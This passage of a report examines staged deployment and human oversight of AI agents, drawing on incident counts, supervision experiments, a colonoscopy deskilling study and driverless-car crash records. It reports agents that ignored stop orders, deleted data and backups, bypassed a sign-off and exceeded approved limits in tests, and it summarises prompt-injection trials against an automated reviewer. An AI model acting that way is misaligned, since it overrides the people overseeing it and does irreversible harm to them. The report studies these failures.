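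| Attempts to stop the system fail | Replika's chatbot continued making sexual advances after users rejected them | An OpenClaw agent went on deleting emails after its user told it to stop, and more than 200 were lost |
| Nobody can repair the damage | Microsoft Copilot resumed false accusations against a journalist three days after their removal | Google's Antigravity agent erased an entire drive partition, and attempts to recover the files largely failed |
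| Permission extends beyond its purpose | Copilot still returned content from code repositories after their owners had made them private | Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access, bypassed a two-person sign-off and took a service offline for about 13 hours |

Less autonomous systems usually failed in what they wrote or said, which a person could still check before relying on it. With more autonomous systems, the failure was more often an action the agent had already completed, and that action could destroy what was needed to reverse it.

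People also had less time to intervene when systems were more autonomous. One coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds. Of the 60 failures in which people had no real chance to stop a visible problem, 54 involved systems with high autonomy. But 49 of the 54 cases of unhealthy dependence involved systems with low autonomy, since repeated conversation is enough to produce it.

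Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from these counts about how often failures occur, because the counts reflect which failures became public. The incidents span 2016 to 2026, and those at high autonomy are mostly recent, so comparing the forms of failure at low and high autonomy is partly a comparison of older and newer products. About two-thirds of the incidents used to develop the 12 types were at low autonomy, which may help explain why no separate type seemed necessary for high autonomy.

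Wang and colleagues' division between more and less autonomous systems also doesn't match the boundary between a supervised stage and full autonomy. They count an agent as highly autonomous if it leads the work while a person approves its proposals, but the same agent would fall in the Agent Incident Registry's second-lowest autonomy group. By their definition, the shop's refund agent could count as highly autonomous in January, when an employee still approved every draft.

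Even so, the examples suggest a weakness in promotion rules that count only errors in drafts. Three months of accurate drafts show that the agent usually decides correctly, but the shop would have to test separately whether anyone could stop forty wrong payments in progress or get the money back.

### Incidents before release

A safeguard that begins when a product reaches customers can't prevent earlier harm. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) covers 22 incidents, disclosed between January 2025 and September 2026, in which AI agents exceeded or tried to exceed the limits their operators had approved. Twelve occurred during evaluations, six in internal tests, and three in training or evaluation environments that reached public services. Only one, the deletion of a production database, occurred in deployment.

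Staging that started at release would therefore have come too late for 21 of the 22. To cover such cases, a developer would have to use staging in its own testing and training, for instance by restricting an agent's network access and permissions and deciding at each step whether to relax them.

The 95% figure covers only these 22 incidents and can't show whether most failures happen before release. Bouke included an incident only if it had a primary source, such as a report from the developer, the evaluator or a government body. AI developers and safety institutes publish detailed reports about what went wrong in their tests, but a shop whose refund agent exceeds its limits has little reason to do the same. Still, even a few well-documented cases show that an agent can affect outsiders before its release.

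## Experiments on human supervision of AI agents

Incident databases rarely record the errors that supervisors catch. Experiments can measure the share caught, because researchers can plant errors and count how many the supervisors notice. In staged deployment, this share limits how much protection human approval provides during the supervised stage. It also affects the decision to move the system to the next stage, which usually relies on the same supervisors' count of errors.

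The refund shop promoted its agent if fewer than 3 drafts in 100 needed correcting. But its managers could see only

corrections per 100 drafts = errors per 100 drafts × share of errors caught.

An agent can pass with almost 6 errors per 100 drafts if employees catch half of the errors, and with almost 21 if they catch one in seven. Poor review lets more errors through and makes the agent look ready for promotion.

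### Supervised chats at Taobao

In August 2024 the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba tested an AI agent on customers of its marketplace Taobao. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. (This is not the Wang team that classified 695 failures.) Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer-service workers, 302 to supervise the agent and 345 to work without it. The experiment covered 680,676 chats.

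The agent could take only standardised questions, which made up about 6% of the chats. A worker supervised each of these chats and could take over at any time, and an algorithm handed the worker any chat that seemed to be going wrong. The workers answered all other questions. This arrangement is close to the escalation model because the agent's messages reached customers without prior approval.

The trial ran from 15 to 31 August. The researchers estimated the agent's effect by comparing how each group's results had changed since the first half of the month, when nobody had the agent.

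For the standardised questions, chats were 16.8% shorter with the supervised agent, but customer ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back about the same issue within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points, though chance could explain that rise (95% confidence interval −0.6 to 5.2). But the rise was statistically significant when the researchers analysed the data by hour instead of by day, so the agent may have left slightly more problems unsolved.

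Ratings rose by 0.09 points for the chats that supervisors handled themselves, and these chats were 1.8% shorter, probably because the supervisors had more attention to spare and switched between conversations less often. Across all chats, duration fell by 3.2%, with no clear change in ratings or repeat contacts.

That overall result depends on the agent's small share of chats. If both effects on ratings stayed the same size, the average rating would start to fall once the agent took more than 18% of chats. The benefit to other customers might grow as the agent relieved workers of more chats, but a trial in which the agent took 6% of chats can't show whether it would grow enough to prevent this.

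### When people took over from the agent

Wang and colleagues matched each of the agent's 11,069 chats with a similar chat handled by a worker without the agent. The table shows how the agent's chats differed from the matched ones. The paper reports logarithmic estimates of duration as percentages, which is roughly right for small changes but makes a 48% fall appear as 64.6%. The durations here are converted to actual percentage changes.

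| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm handed over a technical problem | 44% | +21% | +0.4 points | −0.01 |
| Algorithm handed over an upset customer | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker took over unprompted | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points | −0.52 |
| Agent finished alone | 35% | −48% | −0.6 points | −0.86 |

Human intervention worked well for technical problems, where it took extra time but left ratings and repeat contacts almost unchanged. It worked much less well once customers were upset. Ratings for chats that workers took over on their own initiative were in between, and the drop in repeat contacts for these chats could be due to chance.

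After taking over from the agent, workers also put less effort into chats with upset customers. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical handover, and offered fewer solutions. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, co-author Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu explains that workers know how hard it is to win back a frustrated customer and therefore try less. The algorithm also tended to hand over these chats late, when they were harder to rescue.

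These comparisons are weaker than the main experiment because Alibaba randomised workers, not types of handover. The algorithm selected customers who were already frustrated, and the researchers matched them with customers who had asked similar questions but may have been calm. Some of the selected customers would have been upset with a human too, so unsuccessful handovers account for only part of the 0.93-point drop.

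Pay may have mattered as well. Workers earned a quality bonus on non-standardised chats but were paid only by volume for standardised ones, so they had little financial reason to do good work on chats they took over from the agent. This could help explain why ratings fell where the agent worked and rose elsewhere. It doesn't explain why workers tried harder after technical handovers, since the pay was the same.

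Chats that the agent finished without human intervention account for about two-thirds of the fall in ratings, weighted by their share of all chats. Customers in these chats came back no more often than matched customers, so the agent probably solved as many problems but in a way that people liked less. A supervisor who watches only for failures would have no reason to intervene in these chats.

The experiment compared a supervised agent with no agent. It had no group in which the agent worked unsupervised, so it can't show how much harm the supervision prevented or what effects full autonomy from the start would have had. It also ended too soon to measure slow effects. On 1 September, the day after the trial ended, Alibaba began giving the agent to all workers, which removed the comparison group.

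### Planted commands in coding sessions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that directly measured how often people stop a dangerous action. The coding agent can ask its user to approve each command before running it. In auto mode, an AI classifier checks the commands instead and blocks any that look destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own systems.

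A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while a classifier blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%).

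Without any supervision, all 1,053 commands would have gone ahead, so human approval would have prevented about one harm in seven, far less protection than an approval model seems to offer. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's performance did not decline.

Adding human review to the classifier would have made almost no difference. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so together they would have blocked 89.6% overall. The testers would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. Perhaps the commands that the classifier missed also looked more harmless to the testers.

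If the shop's employees caught errors at the testers' average rate, an agent could make almost 22 errors per 100 drafts and still pass the promotion rule. At the late-session rate of 5%, it could make almost 60 and still pass. These figures are only an illustration, since a wrong refund decision may be easier to recognise than a dangerous command. But a low correction rate is poor evidence of reliability unless the managers also know what share of errors the reviewers catch.

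The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something, which probably made them less careful, but they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The decline over a session is harder to interpret than the average because Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to plant the command. Testers who had seen 50 prompts may have differed from those who had seen five, for instance by approving everything quickly.

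The comparison with the classifier also leaves out how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the same sessions. Readers would need that number to judge the classifier fully, because a check that blocked every command would score 100% on this test and be useless.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because an agent that doesn't stop for approval can work for longer, which makes the product more attractive and can increase paid use. The company published the result a week before making auto mode the default for many of its customers, and by October it was extending the mode to most of its Claude apps. The post does recommend, against the company's interest, that people still review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. An independent replication with developers working on their own code would be more convincing.

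### What real sessions add

The same post reports that, in actual use, Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. The two rates don't measure the same thing. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users stopped paying attention, because most commands are harmless, and users may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. Still, the rates suggest that people engage more with one meaningful decision than with many small ones.

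Some users stop reviewing agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and computer files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and users accepted the risk because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed the command but not its effects. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything, so reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't tell a reviewer what the script will do.

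Anthropic also compared harm in manually approved sessions with harm in auto mode. It used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

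Users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier tasks, like the companies that kept approval for high-stakes work. That would make manual approval look less safe than it is. It could also look safer than it is, if cautious people prefer manual approval and give the agent safer tasks.

Selection by flagging creates the same problem as in the incident registry, because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. An example with invented numbers shows how this could reverse the result:

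| Mode | All sessions | Flagged | Serious harm | Share of flagged sessions | Share of all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 100,000 | 1,000 | 63 | 6.3% | 0.063% |
| Auto mode | 100,000 | 5,000 | 120 | 2.4% | 0.12% |

Here auto mode looks less than half as harmful among flagged sessions, but it produces almost twice as much harm overall. This could happen if the safety systems flagged many auto-mode sessions where nothing serious happened. If they flagged both kinds of session at the same rate, auto mode would be safer on both measures. Anthropic's published percentages are consistent with either case.

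The post also reports that people on business plans who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more pieces of code for review. Flagging doesn't affect this figure, but it does depend on who chose auto mode, since their work may have suited it better. Anthropic doesn't say whether the increase is relative to other users or to the adopters' own earlier output. The figure also doesn't measure the quality of the code.

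### Automated supervision is still supervision

None of these results supports leaving an agent unsupervised. Auto mode still checks every command before it takes effect, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked commands in a row or twenty in a session. The experiment with planted commands therefore compares two kinds of supervision. Full autonomy from the start would be closer to the setting in which Claude Code skips permission checks entirely.

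One evaluation in the post compared an agent with and without automated supervision. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. In these scenarios, a web page or file contains hidden instructions meant to take over the agent. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts when the model had full access and 5.83% when an automated reviewer checked its actions, a reduction of more than two-thirds.

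The attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in 0.09% of attempts on average without supervision and in none of 720 attempts with auto mode. The models already resisted these attacks so well that supervision had little left to prevent. Zero successes in 720 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.4% (by the rule of three), so the test couldn't have detected an improvement on 0.09%. The value of supervision thus depends partly on how often the supervised system fails. It may also differ for ordinary mistakes, which these scenarios didn't test.

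### Errors that look like finished work

Much of an agent's work looks complete and plausible even when it is wrong, which makes its errors harder to recognise than a command that deletes a database. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six small programming tasks each using a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks, contained an error that made the visible checks fail in another third, and contained a silent error that passed them in the rest. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

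People readily noticed the visible failures but found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent errors (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's assurance that the drafts look good would therefore have been almost worthless as a test for promoting the agent to the next stage.

Programming skill helped people fix silent errors, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of these errors and beginners fixed 17%, but the percentages are uncertain because there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

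Visible failures also seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. When a silent error came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied in difficulty, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. If the pattern holds, review will be weakest when an agent has been performing well, which is when its managers are deciding whether to move it to the next stage of deployment. People who supervise partly automated cars face a similar problem.

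*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that would wear reviewers out with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. A fraudster who could use such attacks would not have to wait for the supervised stage to end.

### Measuring the reviewers

A company can measure how much its reviewers catch. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting test actions among the real ones and blocking the tests before they take effect. It also recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. If the approvals turn out to be a formality, the agent has more autonomy than company policy states, and the company has skipped the supervised stage without knowing it.

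At the refund shop, the managers might slip 100 wrong decisions into three months of drafts. If employees catch 40 of them and correct 2 in 100 of the agent's real drafts, the agent's true error rate is probably closer to 5 in 100 than to 2. With 100 planted errors, the catch rate could be off by about 10 percentage points either way, which puts the true error rate between 4 and almost 7 in 100. This assumes the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, but managers may struggle to imitate mistakes they haven't yet discovered.

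Time records are easier to collect but less direct. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), attention may be fading if reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or if they don't get longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. But reviewers might also get faster because they have learned the job. Dissanayake and colleagues provide some support for using time, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

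Feedback may help as well. Between the two halves of that experiment, participants saw which of their solutions had worked. They fixed 28% of the silent errors in the first half and 51% in the second. Practice could explain part of the improvement, because no group did both halves without feedback.

### Trials that vary the agent's autonomy

Few experiments have randomly assigned people to AI systems with different amounts of autonomy. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes close. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through one day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Its assigned tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 went beyond those tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

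One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions automatically and sent the rest to the participant. The third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing whether the assistant could always act, must ask first or could never act.

| Design | People | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Necessary actions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
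| Approve every action | 34 | 18 | 59.6% | 94.1% |
| Model decides what to ask | 44 | 10 | 53.9% | 96.9% |
| Rules written in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | High |

The assistant followed a fixed script, so without supervision it would have carried out all seven unrequested actions. When people had to approve every action, they blocked about four of these, along with about 6% of the necessary actions, which reduced performance slightly. The actions were simulated, and people might have welcomed some of the unrequested ones, since 88% of the first group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. The blocking rate therefore measures how often people kept the assistant to its task, not how much harm they prevented.

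Showing people fewer prompts didn't make them more careful in this experiment. The model sent the second group only ten prompts, including all seven unrequested actions, but these participants blocked slightly fewer of those actions than participants who saw eighteen prompts. Both ten and eighteen prompts may be too few to cause fatigue.

The third group's result is surprising, because rules should let people make decisions before they get tired. But participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when asked. This group is also the least comparable with the others, because Yan assigned participants at random at first but later put all new recruits in it to make up its numbers. The later recruits may have differed from the earlier ones, though all of them joined within two days.

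People caught very different shares of the errors in the three experiments on review:

| Experiment | What people had to catch | How common it was | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A dangerous command | One per session, sometimes after 50 or more prompts | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A silent error in code | One task in three | 39% |
| Yan | An action outside the assigned task | 7 actions in 18 | 60% |

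Catch rates were higher where errors were more common. The tasks and participants differed too much to prove that rarity caused the misses, but it plausibly did, since people who almost never find an error have little reason to keep looking. A reasonably good agent makes few errors, so a real supervised stage may resemble the first row more than the last.

*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) describes a much smaller test, in which researchers ran 25 business tasks by hand, with an unsupervised, unrestricted AI agent, and with an agent that had to pass automatic checks and sometimes ask for confirmation. The unrestricted agent completed 17 tasks and carried out 2 unsafe actions. The restricted agent completed 23 with no unsafe actions, and people intervened in 8.

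This result is encouraging because supervision improved both safety and performance while adding about 1.5 seconds per action. But if the two agents had been equally risky, both unsafe actions would have occurred in the unrestricted condition by chance about one time in four. After 25 tasks without an unsafe action, the restricted agent's true rate could still be as high as 11%. The restricted agent also received more helpful error messages, which may explain most of its higher completion rate.

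In another large trial, *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. The teams with AI produced 50% more ads per worker, but the experiment did not vary how much the agent could do alone.

In *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, a trial registered by Harvard Business School, Bojinov (2026) planned to assign about 2,000 employees of a large company to one of four conditions in February 2026. The conditions compare agents that employees build from local knowledge, a centrally developed agent and Microsoft's standard Copilot. They vary the kind of AI tool, not the amount of approval it needs. The main outcome is the quality of the work, and the registry entry contains no results. Even a clear finding would provide little evidence about harm over several years.

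### Loss of skill

Supervision can also cause gradual harm if people lose the skills they need to judge or replace the system. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. The doctor still performs the examination, so the AI is more an assistant than an agent under supervision, but it raises the same concern about skills that people use less.

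Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, when doctors used AI in only some examinations. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

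If the AI caused this, about 6 patients in 100 left an unassisted examination with an adenoma that the same doctors would previously have found. But a before-and-after study can't separate the effect of the AI from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been busier, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

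Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which is also below the 28.4% from before the AI arrived. A randomised trial had found that this device raises detection by about a fifth. If it did so here, doctors would have found adenomas in about 21% of the same patients without it, close to the 22.4% they achieved unaided. A change in patients or workload would produce this pattern, but so would a loss of skill that affected examinations with and without AI alike. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

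Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous growths, per examination in both periods, so there is no sign that they missed more of them. But these growths are rare, and the study was too small to show for certain whether doctors missed more.

In letters to the journal, other doctors accepted the concern but disagreed about what it meant. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argued that when a tool takes over one part of an examination, doctors may shift their attention to other parts, and that this is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool is absent or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses, not definitive conclusions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review of AI and clinical reasoning,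 found no other study with direct evidence that doctors had lost skills after using AI.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI and after its removal, and counted those in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

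| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' final rate could be anywhere from roughly 23% to 31%, so a moderate loss is still possible. The AI also didn't improve their results while it was on, so they may never have relied on it much and may have had little opportunity to lose skill. The inexperienced doctors did better with AI, and after adjustment for changes in patients, their final rate wasn't clearly different from their first.

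The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided performance, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. They also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection held steady and the best doctors improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on that study, calls it a reassuring signal. But doctors also gain ordinary experience over three years, which could hide some loss of skill from using AI.

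In staged deployment, loss of skill matters most when people have to judge the system or take over from it. Full autonomy from the start would probably erode skills at least as fast, since employees would get no practice, so this harm doesn't by itself favour skipping the supervised stage. But it does make a long supervised stage less effective if employees only approve drafts. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of performance with and without it. The refund shop could have employees decide one request in twenty without seeing the agent's draft. This would keep them in practice and give managers a current estimate of the employees' own error rate, which in the earlier example determined whether staging reduced or increased harm.

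## Longer records: driverless cars and automated benefit decisions

Most experiments on supervising AI agents last between an hour and a few weeks, which is too short for slow harms to build up. Driverless cars and automated benefit decisions have been in use for years, and public bodies have counted much of what went wrong. The car companies all staged their launches in some way. Michigan came much closer to full autonomy from the start when it let a computer system decide who had committed unemployment fraud.

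### Two ways to stage a car

A car company can limit where its cars drive and how many there are, or limit what they do without a person ready to take over. These choices are independent, and companies have combined them differently.

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, limited both. From 2017, it carried members of the public in Phoenix with a safety driver, an employee at the wheel who could take over if necessary. It opened a driverless service there in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024. These launch dates come from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body.

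Google had also tried an intermediate level of autonomy. Around 2013 it lent employees cars that drove themselves on freeways, on condition that the employees kept watching the road. Cameras in the cars recorded some of them using their phones, putting on make-up and napping. John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, told Reuters in 2017 that people who had lost track of the traffic found it hard to take over. Google gave up on partial automation and aimed for cars that would need no help from the passenger.

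The trial's results match the laboratory evidence that people review poorly when errors are rare, and IIHS gives the same warning about the partly automated cars now on sale. Waymo still had a supervised stage, but its supervisors were trained employees. Trained supervisors can also fail. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone.

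Tesla gave many customers access to a system with low autonomy. In October 2020 it gave a few customers a test version of "Full Self-Driving", which steers, brakes and turns on city streets while the driver supervises. For a while, other customers needed a high score for careful driving to get access, so the rule for expanding access was based on their driving and not on the software's performance. By November 2022 anyone in North America who had paid for the feature could use it.

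Tesla publishes safety statistics for its driver assistance, but in a June letter to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, Senator Markey's office (2026) criticised them for "serious statistical problems". NHTSA investigated Autopilot, Tesla's older system, and found in 2024 that foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes.

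Tesla's robotaxi service began much more narrowly in June 2025, with about a dozen cars in Austin, each with a human monitor on board, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). A year later some of the cars were running without monitors.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, removed its safety drivers in stages, as Waymo did, but then expanded quickly. In June 2022 it got permission to charge for driverless rides in part of San Francisco at night. By August 2023 it also had driverless cars in Phoenix and Austin. That month, California allowed it to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and Cruise halved its San Francisco fleet at the state's request.

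On 2 October 2023, another driver's car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and said the company had left the dragging out of its first account. Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere within days, and General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024.

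Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, and the fault did serious harm only because somebody was under the car. Slower expansion would have made such an accident less likely by putting fewer Cruise cars on the road that night, but it would not have revealed the fault any sooner.

| Service | Autonomy | Places and fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Safety drivers first, then none | One city after another over several years |
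| Cruise | Safety drivers first, then none | Part of one city, then three cities in little more than a year |
| Tesla driver assistance | The customer always supervises | Most North American roads after about two years |
| Tesla robotaxi | Monitors first, then some cars without | About a dozen cars in one city, then gradual growth |

None of these companies put driverless cars on every road on the first day, so the crash records can show how a staged system compares with human drivers, but not how it compares with full autonomy from the start.

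### Waymo's crashes and the human benchmark

Waymo has by far the longest driverless record, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, with about 3 instead of the expected 58.

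The reduction varies with the type of crash:

| Crashes with any injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian hit | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 |
| Cyclist hit | 65 | 9 |

Rear-end crashes fell least, probably because the other driver usually causes them. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined the reports that all US operators of automated cars had filed with NHTSA. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Driverless cars could provoke some of these collisions by braking abruptly, but Jang found no sign that they were stationary unusually often when hit from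 behind.

The "expected" column requires a benchmark for human driving, which Waymo builds from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most, because busy central streets have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police.

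Adjusting for location matters a great deal, because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco benchmark and 1.95 on the Phoenix one. A company that operated only in Phoenix and drove as well as local drivers would appear 48% safer than the average benchmark for all of Waymo's areas. Correcting for unreported crashes matters less, raising Waymo's reduction in injury crashes from about 74% to 82%.

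Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. The benchmark also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so it is easier to beat than a sober, attentive driver would be.

Part of the reduction in injuries comes from cars having nobody in them. Jang found that 52% of crashes in driverless operation involved an empty car, compared with 3% of crashes under supervision. In Jang's severity comparison, injuries occurred in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human-driven crashes, but the driverless figure was 44% when the car had a passenger. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap in severity. They do reduce harm per mile, but that isn't evidence of better driving, and a car driving to a pickup isn't transporting anyone.

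This also complicates any comparison between Waymo's own stages. Without a safety driver, each car carries one fewer person who could be hurt, so injuries per crash would fall even if the cars drove exactly as before.

Other evidence supports a large reduction. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Waymo employees Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered the first 56.7 million driverless miles and also found the largest improvement at intersections. Liability insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety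 features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

The most independent study, from IIHS, covers 2021 to 2024. Companies must report scrapes involving automated cars that a human driver would never mention to the police, so the researchers read 736 crash reports from several companies and kept the 22% that a reasonable person would have reported. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer than human drivers in the same places. Injury crashes were 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

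The results differed between cities. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven little there. The company reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but that figure covers a longer period and uses the company's own adjustment for neighbourhoods. Waymo's safety advantage is well supported overall, but its size in a particular city depends heavily on which crashes researchers count and how they build the benchmark.

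### What Waymo knew when it expanded

Most of this evidence arrived after the decisions it might have informed. Waymo (2023) reported two police-reportable collisions in its first million driverless miles, but by then the company was already carrying passengers in driverless cars in two cities. At the rates in the IIHS study, human drivers would have had about four collisions over the same distance. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would still have had two or fewer about one time in four, so the difference could easily have been luck.

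A million miles is far too few to compare serious-injury rates. Human drivers are in 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles on Waymo's benchmark. By the rule of three, a company's cars would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that they did better.

Waymo therefore had to use other evidence to decide when to move to the next stage. The company says that before it releases a version of its software, it decides whether that version is ready using a "safety case", a structured argument backed by test results. Its early evidence included reconstructions of fatal crashes and tests of how well the system avoids collisions. The later crash record suggests that Waymo's decisions were mostly right, but outsiders can't tell how much the slow expansion contributed to that record. If Waymo had opened in all five areas in 2020, its record might have been equally good,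 or its software might not have been ready for San Francisco's traffic.

### Why comparing companies doesn't isolate staging

Waymo expanded slowly and has a good record, while Cruise expanded quickly and lost its permits. The two companies also had different software, sensors and managers, so staging may not explain the difference. Tesla differs even more from Waymo, because it relies on cameras while Waymo also uses radar and lasers.

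Crash rates for the other companies are also mostly missing. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report certain crashes, but not how far their cars drove. IIHS counted 89 police-reportable crashes for Waymo and 50 for Cruise, including those with a safety driver. Without Cruise's mileage, these counts don't show whether its cars were much more dangerous than Waymo's or somewhat safer.

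A comparison of crash rates can be badly wrong even when it includes an estimate of mileage, as happened with Tesla's robotaxis. They had 14 crashes in their first eight months. Fortune (2026) used an estimate of 800,000 miles to calculate a rate of one crash every 57,000 miles. It compared this with its figure for the average American, one every 500,000 miles, and concluded that the robotaxis crashed about eight times as often.

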